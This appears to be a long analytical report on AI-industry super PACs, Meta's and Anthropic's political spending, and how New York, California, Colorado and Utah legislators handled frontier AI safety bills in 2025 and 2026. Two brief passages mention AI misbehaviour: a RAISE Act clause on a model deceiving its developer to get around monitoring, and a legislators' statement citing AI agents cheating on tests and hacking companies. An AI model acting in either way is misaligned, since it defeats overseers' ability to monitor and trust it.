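Meta set up its own super PACs for state races. The day after Leading the Future launched, Meta announced Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, which would support state candidates of any party who favour the technology industry. In September 2025 it added the American Technology Excellence Project for state races nationwide. Jenkins (2025), in *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*, reported that Meta was prepared to spend tens of millions of dollars on each. Brian Baker, a Republican strategist who helps run the national group, said it wanted state legislators who would "champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries."

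Meta put $65 million into these efforts but had taken back $25 million by mid-October 2026, according to *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). That left the committees at most $40 million of Meta's money to spend.

Their actual spending is harder to determine because the records are scattered among the states. A Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on Texas's state primaries in early 2026, according to The Texas Tribune. A Meta-linked committee for state and local races had received $2.8 million and spent $1.4 million, according to ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project*. The two spending totals may overlap. In California, Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of all contributions to outside groups active in legislative races, as Johnson and Kimelman (2026) found in *Google and Meta spent big this election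 cycle*.

Advertising tends to have more effect in state legislative races than in better-known contests, and state legislators wrote the first AI safety laws. Meta's money therefore went where it was most likely to deter the officials who matter most to those laws. But Meta also has other interests in state policy. It owns data centres in Texas, where legislators plan to consider data centre rules in 2027, so a Texas legislator who receives or fears Meta's money may not connect it with AI safety rules.

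Supporters of regulation had little money to counter Meta in these races. Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group, started a California committee in July 2025 with about $120,000. Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, and Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, who lead a national task force of legislators on state AI policy, responded publicly to the new super PACs. "America wins on AI by earning public trust, not by steamrolling statehouses," they told Jenkins. Their response is some evidence against deterrence, though frightened legislators would have had no reason to make a statement.

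### The network's case and its threat

Leading the Future says it favours AI regulation as long as it is mainly federal. Vlasto told CNBC that the network wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" and that Congress should act soon, while the technology is still young. He denied that the network opposes state laws in general and pointed to its support for the final version of New York's RAISE Act, after amendments weakened the bill's reporting requirements and penalties. In May 2026 the network endorsed three Democrats who had said AI needs regulation. Vlasto told Axios that its candidates would pass a "strong and smart national regulatory framework" to create jobs and win the race against China.

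The network's other main argument is about China. At the launch, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quoted Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz. He wrote that without the right policies the United States could lose its lead in AI, along with its economic strength and national security. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, told NOTUS that Chinese dominance of AI would expose American children and communities to exploitation.

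These are serious arguments, but they apply to some rules much more than others. A law that let a state block the release of a model could delay an American developer by months, while one that requires a developer to publish a safety plan and report incidents costs a company of OpenAI's size very little. The argument about conflicting state laws is strongest if Congress is about to pass a national standard, and by July 2026 it had not passed one.

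In its launch announcement, the network made this case and also warned that it would oppose policies that stifle innovation, help China overtake the United States in AI or make AI's benefits harder to obtain, "and those who support that agenda." It promised scorecards of legislators' records. It also said it aimed to "reshape the political environment around innovation policy", which suggests that its founders wanted to influence more officials than they could help to elect or defeat.

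In its announcement, the network objected to "unduly constraining or delaying AI development" but didn't say which bills would count, and almost any safety rule constrains development a little. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, a threat works because every candidate knows exactly what the group wants. A vague threat could make cautious officials avoid the whole subject, including rules the network would accept. It could also fail, because officials who don't know what would provoke an attack can't be sure of preventing one. The network made its terms clearer by supporting the amended RAISE Act, but it kept attacking Bores after that weaker version became law.

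Another group, the nonprofit Innovation Council Action, planned to publish its terms for backing or opposing legislators. The group, which was backed by White House adviser David Sacks, would base its decisions on scores of legislators' support for President Trump's AI agenda, according to Axios. A Republican considering a vote for safety rules might therefore have to worry about the president's allies as well as the industry's money. If that legislator then voted against the rules, it would be difficult to tell which of the two had changed the vote.

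### Advertisements that leave out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates and found that both networks often left AI out. Leading the Future funded an advertisement in Utah saying that Ben McAdams, a Democrat, had "fought back against MAGA", and one in Texas calling Chris Gober, a Republican, a "MAGA warrior". The Texas advertisement came closest to mentioning AI when it referred to investment in technology to "defeat China".

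Like crypto in 2024, AI policy decides few people's votes, so advertisements about other subjects work better. AI is also unpopular. In a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC was helping, according to the Intercept's analysis. A rival super PAC that wants stricter rules commissioned the poll, and people often say a fact would change their vote when it would not. Even so, a consultant who had seen such a result would be unlikely to mention AI in an advertisement.

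As in the crypto campaign, politicians can see who is paying even if voters can't. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, who studies money in politics, told The Texas Tribune that officials would probably listen to the industry and "may be afraid of making them angry by going against them." Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, saw the same spending as an effort to "elect kindred spirits" rather than to change anyone's mind.

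The pattern of spending in Texas supports Roberts. American Mission concentrated on open seats and on Republicans who already wanted fewer regulations. In the first round of one primary near Lubbock, Tom Sell won 40 percent of the vote, more than twice as much as any rival. American Mission stayed out of that round, then spent $579,000 to help him in the runoff. Helping a clear favourite can add to the network's record of victories and earn a future congressman's gratitude, but it does little to show that the network can defeat someone.

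Some losing candidates still thought the spending mattered. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC in the network spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent. He told Wieder, in *'I got crushed'*, that a grassroots candidate could not compete with that kind of money. The wide margin suggests he would probably have lost without the advertisements. Even so, his account of the race may influence a state legislator considering a run for Congress more than the margin does.

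If a candidate wins after a month of advertisements about loyalty to Trump rather than AI, the victory is no evidence that voters dislike AI safety rules. Officials can still believe, correctly, that such rules are popular. But the rules' popularity may not protect an official who backs them, because the super PAC can attack on ethics, immigration or anything else that polls badly. The official's best defence is to tell voters who is paying for the advertisements, which takes money or press coverage.

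### Public First

Supporters of safety rules tried to raise money to counter the industry's super PACs. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. It works with three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC gives to the other two.

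Carson's stated aim was to make officials less afraid, as his "Death Star" remark suggested. In June 2026 he promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). He added that leaders now took a greater political risk by ignoring public demand for safeguards than by supporting safeguards, which is close to a threat of his own. He expected public opinion to make up for a smaller budget, and told NOTUS that his side had $50 million and 85 percent of public sentiment, while the other side had $100 million and 15 percent.

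Public First's totals, like its rival's, need to be read with care. It pledged $50 million at first, and said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Outsiders cannot check the June figure, because the nonprofit's accounts are not public in the way a super PAC's are. According to Koltai's figures from the super PACs' filings, the nonprofit had sent them $24.3 million by November. It may have spent the rest on issue advertising and staff, or kept it.

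By mid-July the three super PACs had spent $16.6 million on congressional races, about 70 percent of what Leading the Future had spent. The difference in reserves looked much larger. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, Leading the Future's lead committee had $31.5 million at the end of June and Public First's super PACs together had about $2.1 million, but the nonprofit could send them more at any time. Officials could look up how much money was available to attack them, but they had to take Carson's word that help would come.

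Public First had supported candidates in only 11 races by early July, though Carson planned to reach 50 or 60. It also had little need to defend anyone, because the two networks mostly avoided each other's races and Bores was the only congressional candidate whom Leading the Future spent money to oppose. In the other races, Public First spent money to reward candidates it liked or to invest in them.

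The reasons for some of those choices were only loosely connected to safety rules. Defending Our Values spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican who told the Texas Tribune she wanted uniform national regulations and would help turn Trump's AI framework into law. That framework urges Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. In Utah, Public First spent more than $950,000 on Celeste Maloy, who had succeeded Stewart in Congress. The group said she had worked on AI regulation and shown leadership with Republicans. Her opponent, Phil Lyman, told Wieder that the spending "makes you wonder if he's still really controlling that seat."

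This record would have only mildly reassured an official deciding whether to sponsor a safety bill. Public First had money and was willing to help members of both parties, but the record did not show that they got this help because they had sponsored strong bills.

### Anthropic's gifts and other donors from AI companies

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In the first announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it hoped to promote policies including transparency from the developers of the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. In the second, Anthropic (2026) went further, saying that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties and, as a last resort, slow or block the release of a dangerous model.

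In July, Anthropic said that neither gift could be used to influence an election at any level of government. The February announcement had not mentioned this limit, and much of the press described the money as election spending, as in Bloomberg Government's headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). A week after the first gift, Public First's Democratic arm put $450,000 into supporting Bores, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). If the limit was followed, that money came from other donors.

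But if Anthropic pays for public education that the nonprofit would have carried out anyway, the nonprofit can spend other donors' money on elections instead. The gifts may also raise the legal limit on what the nonprofit can spend on campaigns. If campaigning can be at most 49 percent of its spending, every dollar it spends on policy work allows up to 49/51 of a dollar, or about 96 cents, for elections. Spending Anthropic's $40 million on policy would then allow about $38 million of election spending from other sources. The restriction stops Anthropic from paying directly for an attack or a defence, but its money still makes Public First stronger in elections.

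The company's staff can give their own money without that restriction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave that super PAC more than $2 million, according to Axios. Carson told CNBC that Public First had also received donations from employees of Google DeepMind and X. The two largest donors to Dream NYC, a separate super PAC that supported Bores, were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee who both work on AI safety.

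OpenAI's president was funding one side while some of its employees funded the other, so news reports simplify when they describe the contest as OpenAI against Anthropic, as they often do. Both companies have stressed that the political groups are independent of them. An official who opposes Leading the Future may still have supporters at OpenAI, but that offers little reassurance because the president can give far more than the staff.

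### Whether Anthropic is buying its own rules

Critics of money in politics don't accept that one side's spending undoes the harm done by the other's. Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic, along with OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz, in a very small group buying influence over the rules for its own products. It says this group has given more than $180 million for the 2026 elections, and that such sums drown out voters, independent experts and everyone else the rules will affect. The total is probably higher than the amount received, since it equals Leading the Future's announced $140 million plus Anthropic's $40 million, but the objection would hold for a much smaller sum.

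A more specific suspicion is that Anthropic wants rules that hurt its competitors. A company that already tests its models and publishes safety plans would pay less to comply with a law requiring both than a rival that does neither. Small developers might struggle to afford compliance.

Anthropic replied to part of this in February, writing that effective governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less" and that transparency rules should apply only to companies developing the most powerful models. The reply is good on small developers, since a law with a high enough threshold doesn't apply to them. It is weaker on large rivals, because a rule can increase scrutiny of Anthropic and still burden another company more. The July proposals are better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because a government with the power to block a release could use it against Anthropic's own models,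 and federal export controls had already taken the company's models offline in June 2026.

None of this answers the Campaign Legal Center's complaint about who gets heard. Even if Anthropic's motives are good, officials who rely on a network it helps to fund may hesitate to support rules that Anthropic dislikes. This counter-spending can protect a legislator who wants published safety plans and outside testing, but one who wants to halt the development of more powerful models can't rely on it.

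### Where the two sides agree

The two networks' policies are more alike than their advertisements about Bores suggest. Both want a federal framework, protection for children online and an American lead over China. Leading the Future accepted the final RAISE Act. Carson told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order."

Public First and Leading the Future disagree mainly about how strict federal rules should be and what should happen until Congress passes them. Public First wants state laws to stay in force until Congress passes something at least as good. Leading the Future considers strict state laws a problem in themselves and wants a national standard to replace them soon. Anthropic's proposals for civil penalties and a power to block releases go well beyond anything in Leading the Future's public statements.

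A member of Congress can satisfy much of both programmes by calling for a strong national framework and leaving the details for later. But a state legislator writing a bill must specify what developers have to report, how large the penalties are and whether the state can act before Congress does, and a stricter answer on any of these points makes the legislator a more likely target.

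## How state officials behaved under pressure, 2025 and 2026

California adopted AI safety rules in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois by September 2026, all within roughly a year of Leading the Future announcing its launch. Election money did not stop state officials from legislating, but it may have changed what they were willing to put in the laws. New York is the most revealing case. Its governor tried to replace a strict bill the same week the network began advertising against the bill's author. Lobbyists, her own donors and a president hostile to state AI laws were also pressing her at the time, and similar pressures overlapped in Colorado and Utah.

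### California's lighter bill

Meta announced its super PAC for California state races on 26 August 2025. In September, legislators approved SB 53, Scott Wiener's successor to the vetoed SB 1047, and Governor Newsom signed it at the end of the month.

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and the results of their safety tests. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and each violation can cost them up to $1 million. The law also protects whistleblowers and expands access to cloud computing for smaller developers and researchers, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026 as the first state law to require standard safety disclosures, according to Cooley's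 *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The law does not forbid a company to release a model that fails the company's own tests. It also does not require developers to hire an outside auditor, although California's working group of experts had recommended third-party audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) points out.

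City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) says that SB 53 changed significantly at the behest of AI developers. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, names OpenAI among the companies that helped to weaken it. Meta's super PAC probably had little to do with the changes. Newsom had rejected the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier, before any AI super PAC existed, so Wiener already had good reason to write a lighter bill. Term limits also barred Newsom from running for governor again, so a committee for state races had little to threaten him with. Many of the legislators who approved the bill did face upcoming elections. Their votes are some evidence against deterrence, but the evidence is weak because voting for such a light bill took little courage.

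### What New York's legislature passed

New York's legislature had passed a much stricter bill in June 2025. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, and the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) lists 40 other Assembly members. Earlier amendments had removed a requirement to hire outside auditors and a section protecting whistleblowers, according to MultiState. Bores's office said state labour law already covered most of what was in the whistleblower section. Neither change can have been a response to Leading the Future, which did not yet exist.

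The bill applied to any company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations and over $100 million in computing to train. The bill also covered some cheaper models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. "Critical harm" meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI system committing what would be a serious crime if a person did it.

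A company covered by the bill had to:

- write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and give the attorney general access to nearly all of the rest;
- record its safety tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them;
- put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- hold back any model whose release would create such a risk;
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

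The ban on releasing dangerous models was the most demanding of these duties, because a company could have to withhold a product based on its own test results. It was also the easiest to criticise on the merits. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk", a phrase the bill did not define. Courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness, but they have little established practice to draw on for frontier models.

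Industry groups fought the RAISE Act with ordinary lobbying and advertising. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against this and other New York bills, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Its Google ads on the act cost just under $60,000 and appeared more than six million times. The whole effort cost less than a twentieth of the $8.2 million that Leading the Future later spent against Bores.

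None of this stopped the bill in the legislature, and by November the same groups were lobbying Governor Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

### The governor's rewrite

In New York, a governor who dislikes parts of a bill can negotiate "chapter amendments". She signs the bill as it stands, and legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill with the agreed changes. Hochul waited almost six months before sending the RAISE Act back on 9 December 2025 with its entire text crossed out and California's wording in its place. One person involved described the message to sponsors as "Take it or leave it", according to Issie Lapowsky, who first reported the draft in Transformer.

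The sponsors did neither. They won back several provisions in ten days of bargaining, and Hochul signed the act on 19 December. The state senate passed the agreed changes by 58 votes to 1 in January, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). The vote carried out a deal already made, so it is poor evidence of how many senators preferred the weaker text. Hochul signed the changes on 27 March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

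The table compares the three versions. The governor's column comes from Lapowsky's and Dayen's accounts of her draft, and the last column comes from the text of the amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| | As passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
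| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Smaller models distilled from frontier models | Included if computing cost over $5 million | Left out | Left out |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors kept the 72-hour reporting deadline but lost much of its scope. The original bill required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if the theft gave clear evidence of increased risk. The amended law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. One kind of incident is still reportable even if no one is hurt: a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

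The switch from training costs to revenue also means that the heaviest duties would not apply to a well-funded laboratory that builds a very powerful model before it sells anything. Transformer gave Safe Superintelligence, the company founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, as a likely example.

The final law goes beyond California's on some points. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who must pay for it, and the department can write further rules, including new reporting requirements. In City & State New York, Gounardes called it "the strongest law in the country". San Francisco Public Press called the law nearly indistinguishable from California's in its effect.

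Gounardes has the better case on reporting, since a regulator can add requirements without another vote in Albany, but his critics have the better case on dangerous models. The amended law fines large developers that break their own safety frameworks, including by releasing a dangerous model they had promised to hold back, but each developer decides what to promise.

### Who wanted the changes

Tech:NYC, an association of New York technology companies, had said openly that it wanted the RAISE Act to look more like California's law, according to Dayen. Axios reported that AI companies and startups asked for the same thing. Tech:NYC's Julie Samuels argued that matching laws in the two states would "help create a de facto national standard" while Congress failed to set one, according to Fox News. This is a reasonable argument for common definitions and forms but a weaker one for dropping the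 release ban, because a developer can satisfy both a strict state and a lenient one by following the stricter rule.

Hochul's draft went further than Tech:NYC had wanted. Lapowsky's sources said the association had preferred some of the RAISE Act's own wording to California's.

After the signing, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law. OpenAI's Chris Lehane still wanted a single federal standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction", according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for her amendments but complained that the law still added to a patchwork of state rules.

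Leading the Future had attacked the earlier version as a "clear example" of state laws that would help China win. According to CNBC, it changed its position because of Hochul's changes. It probably found the amended law acceptable because a developer already complying with SB 53 has to do little more for New York, and because the law does not let the state hold up a product. The network's position suggests that legislators can safely write disclosure laws with modest fines, but that a state power to stop a release would provoke an attack.

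### Whether the super PAC frightened Hochul

Bores told Rolling Stone, in remarks relayed by Fox News, that the backers of the campaign against him also wanted Governor Hochul, who was up for re-election in 2026, "to be intimidated by the idea they might target her next." One person who had read her draft told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Lapowsky also noted that Leading the Future started advertising many months before the congressional primary, when few voters would be paying attention, which suggests it had the RAISE Act decision in mind.

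Hochul's office denied that donations had influenced her. "Campaign donations have no impact on government decisions," a spokesperson said. In her approval memo, Hochul based her objection on the bill's content, writing that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity."

The advertisement can hardly have caused the rewrite, since the two appeared in the same week and her staff must have prepared the draft earlier. If the super PAC did frighten Hochul, it did so through its announcements, which had named New York among its first four states in August and Bores as a target in November. Chamon and Kaplan's model predicts that an official will give way before any advertisement runs. But the same sequence would follow if the super PAC had played no part, so the timing is weak evidence of its influence.

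Fundraising is another possible explanation for her conduct. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future who had opposed the bill for months, held fundraisers for her shortly before the rewrite. So did Bores, whose event raised $250,000. Dayen's sources suspected that she had left the bill on her desk to raise as much as possible from both sides. If they were right, money mattered as a reward, and fear isn't needed to explain what she did.

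The best comparison is with California in 2024, when Newsom vetoed a strict safety bill. He faced a large local technology industry and heavy lobbying, but no AI super PAC existed yet. Hochul faced much the same situation plus a super PAC, and she signed a weaker version of her state's bill. Unlike Newsom, she could copy a law that another large Democratic state had already passed and companies had accepted. Copying it let her claim a victory on safety and please the industry.

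Public opinion gave her little reason to weaken the bill. A poll cited by Transformer found that 84 percent of New Yorkers backed it. But few voters would notice whether a safety law included a release ban, so she could expect most of the credit whichever version she signed.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act despite the president's threats. She sent her draft to the legislature on 9 December 2025, Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws on 11 December, and she signed the act on 19 December. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine thought that both New York's law and California's could be prime targets for a federal challenge.

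Her later concessions are also evidence against the idea that she acted out of fear of the super PAC. Between 9 and 19 December she restored the 72-hour deadline, raised the fine for repeat violations and accepted an office with powers that California's law lacks. A governor who feared the super PAC would have had good reason to keep the text that industry had asked for. The record best supports the explanation that she sympathized with the industry, had a convenient model to copy and had faced months of lobbying. The super PAC may have strengthened her resolve, but the only public evidence is one anonymous "gut reaction" and the opinion of the man it was attacking.

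### Colorado and the federal lawsuits

Colorado made the clearest retreat of the period, though not on an AI safety rule. Its 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive state AI law according to Jenkins, dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring. Governor Jared Polis publicly expressed reservations when he signed it, and in August 2025 legislators delayed it until June 2026.

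Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies largely on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

Legal pressure fits this sequence better than election money does, because Colorado was not among the four states where Leading the Future said it would start work. But the lawsuits cannot be the whole explanation. The governor had had doubts for two years, and legislators had already needed more time once. With the June start date approaching, they had to act soon or let a law they were unsure about take effect. The Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement that federal law could override laws like Colorado's came on 1 July, too late to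 have influenced the rewrite.

A super PAC's threat weakens as more legislators support a bill, but the threat of a lawsuit does not. A court order would block the law no matter how many legislators had voted for it, even if its sponsors won every election.

### Utah and the White House

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, is the best example of a legislator who refused to back down. Early in 2026 the White House pressed him to drop his AI transparency bill, one of the first targets of the administration's campaign against state AI laws, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his campaign for the state senate that year, he attacked AI super PACs and the money of "tech oligarchs." He won the primary in June, which Axios treated as winning the seat. "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't," he said.

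The pressure on Fiefia came from the White House, and Axios names no AI super PAC that spent money against him. For a Republican in Utah, a president's displeasure is probably more dangerous than super PAC spending, so his success suggests that a legislator can survive a fight over AI rules. It doesn't show how he would have fared against several million dollars of advertising on immigration or taxes. He had also led a national group of legislators on AI policy before the pressure began, which makes him less likely than most to give up the subject.

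### What legislators have said

Bores and Gounardes have described the pressure in detail. When Hochul's draft became public, Gounardes wrote that New York could lead on AI safety or "cave to the pressure of the same Big Tech and VC bullies" who supported Trump's plan to block state laws. He had told Transformer in October that he had not seen lobbying so intense since two years earlier, when social media companies tried to stop a bill of his that later became law.

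Bores distinguished between companies that argued with him and those that only spent money. He had sent leading AI companies an early draft about a year before the fight reached the governor, and a second draft before he introduced the bill. Some offered "very substantive engagement". Others, particularly venture capital groups in California, gave him no comments and later paid for the loudest opposition. He told Transformer that this kind of money had "drowned out" the debate. In The Nation in June 2026, however, he wrote that his side had won in Albany despite industry opposition and a clash with the governor's office (Bores, 2026).

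These accounts come from people with something to gain. Bores was running for Congress as the candidate the industry feared, and a story about intimidation helped him. His allies told a similar story. Shaunna Thomas, who co-founded a super PAC that supported him, said the industry was treating him as a defector from technology and trying to "teach someone in a similar position not to do it", according to Wimbish in The American Prospect. Her remark is about what the spenders wanted, not whether they deterred anyone.

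The sponsors of the frontier AI safety laws evidently did not back down. On 3 September 2026, ten weeks after Bores lost his primary, five legislators behind those laws in California, New York and Illinois published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The statement cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies, and called on AI companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing the development of more powerful models, with independent third-party verification. The other signatories were Wiener and the Illinois legislators Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen.

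A coordinated slowdown would go well beyond the laws these legislators had passed. Leading the Future had objected at its launch to rules that delay AI development, so a frightened sponsor would have had good reason to avoid the idea. The statement does not mention super PACs or campaign money. It says AI is moving faster than governments and asks companies to act voluntarily, but adds that this would not replace legislation.

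The Illinois signatures are especially useful evidence because at least two legislators there saw a frontier safety law through after the threat was public. Illinois was one of Leading the Future's first four states, and its law must have come after the network's launch because California's law was the first of its kind.

But the signatories are the people least likely to be deterred, because they had all committed themselves to the issue and each had a law to defend. In the worked example of a spending threat, money would have most effect on an official who mildly favours a bill and has not yet put their name to it. Such a person would have no reason to sign a joint statement or talk to a reporter about AI.

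None of these legislators said that a super PAC had made them drop or soften a bill, and Bores's account of intimidation concerned someone else. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because few politicians would admit that money had frightened them. Suppose that 20 legislators had given up safety bills out of fear and that each had a 2 percent chance of saying so publicly. The chance that all 20 would keep quiet is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67 percent. Legislators would therefore probably stay silent even if deterrence were common, just as they would if nobody had been afraid.

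In 2026, while Leading the Future was spending millions against Bores, he and Gounardes sponsored a bill requiring AI-made content to carry data about its origin. It passed the Assembly 141 to 0 and the Senate 60 to 1, according to O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026). Colleagues were plainly not afraid to be seen voting with him on AI. This is only a little evidence of how they act under pressure, though, because deepfakes are an easy subject. A bill to restore the release ban would have been a much harder test.

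### What counts of bills can show

State legislators introduced nearly 1,100 AI bills in 2025, according to figures from the tracking firm MultiState cited by Jenkins. More than 100 became law. These totals show that the industry had not deterred state legislators from taking up AI, but they are almost useless for judging whether it deterred them from backing AI safety rules, which were a very small share of the bills.

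By MultiState's count, New York enacted ten AI-related laws in 2025, and only the RAISE Act was an AI safety rule. The others included a requirement that companion chatbots have a plan for users who mention self-harm, a rule on advertisements with synthetic performers, and a budget bill with $90 million for a computing project. Laws and bills in 2026 were just as varied. In October, Pennsylvania's governor signed a law against deceptive advertising made with AI, and a legislator there introduced an online gambling bill with a clause on AI, according to Sidley's *AI Monitor Developments* (2026). A tracker could count both as AI bills, but neither would require a developer to test a model for catastrophic risks.

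California and New York enacted frontier safety laws in 2025, and Illinois had brought the total to at least three states by September 2026. The number rose, but three laws are too few to establish a trend, and the total doesn't show how many would have been enacted without super PACs. Growing public concern about AI could have raised the total while fear of industry spending lowered it.

Counting laws also treats strong and weak ones as equal. The RAISE Act counts as one law whether in the form the legislature passed or the form Hochul accepted. If election money makes legislators cautious, the effect should appear mainly in what they leave out of their bills, and comparing successive drafts would capture some of it. The New York bill lost its outside audit provision before the super PAC existed and its release ban after the super PAC had made its threat, but lobbyists had opposed the bill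 all along, so the threat may not explain the second change.

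## The campaign against Alex Bores, November 2025 to June 2026

Alex Bores lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June 2026 by four percentage points. The Leading the Future network had spent seven months and about $8 million trying to defeat him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, held much the same views on AI. Lasher, a fellow member of the state Assembly, had co-sponsored Bores's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*.

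The district covers Midtown Manhattan and the Upper East and Upper West Sides. Campbell and Wuthmann (2026), in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*, reported that the district has more than six times as many Democrats as Republicans, so the primary effectively decided who would hold the seat. Jerry Nadler, who had been in Congress for more than three decades, was retiring, and eight Democrats ran to succeed him. Besides Bores and Lasher, the best known were Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican who had become a prominent critic of Donald Trump.

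### Why Leading the Future chose him

Bores learned on 16 November 2025 that the network had made him its first target and would spend "millions" against him. Bores recalled in The Nation that it put the figure at $10 million or more three weeks later. The network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, cited the RAISE Act as the reason. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025) reports that they grouped it with "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow American progress.

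Vlasto also told Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that Bores was a tool of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them worry about an AI catastrophe. Bores answered that the network was "searching for a boogeyman." Some members of the movement did want him to win, and one asked others on its online forum to help, in *Consider supporting Alex Bores*. But their support during the campaign is not evidence that he was acting for them when he wrote the bill.

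After the network endorsed the weakened RAISE Act, it needed another reason to keep attacking Bores, who wrote the bill. CNBC reported that the network opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stricter version. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the network also wants Congress to take the lead on AI. Bores had promised to regulate AI in Congress too, so by the network's own principles he would have mattered more there than in Albany.

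Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that the network was using the attack to warn other politicians that they would become targets if they led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Bores doesn't fit that description well, because he had sent AI companies two drafts of the RAISE Act and some had given him detailed comments. A legislator in another state could easily conclude that consulting the industry offers no protection.

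Bores was also a convenient target. He held no seat in Congress, and Weigel thought he was nowhere near the front of the field. Any one candidate in an eight-person race will probably lose, so the network had a good chance of being able to point to a defeat even if its advertisements had no effect.

### What the advertisements attacked

Bores predicted that the network would avoid the subject of AI, because polls showed broad support for safety rules. He was "mostly right", according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). The exception was the first advertisement, a 42-second attack on the RAISE Act. Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, spent nearly $120,000 on it in December. City & State (2026) reported that Think Big spent $326,000 the next month on a second advertisement, about immigration.

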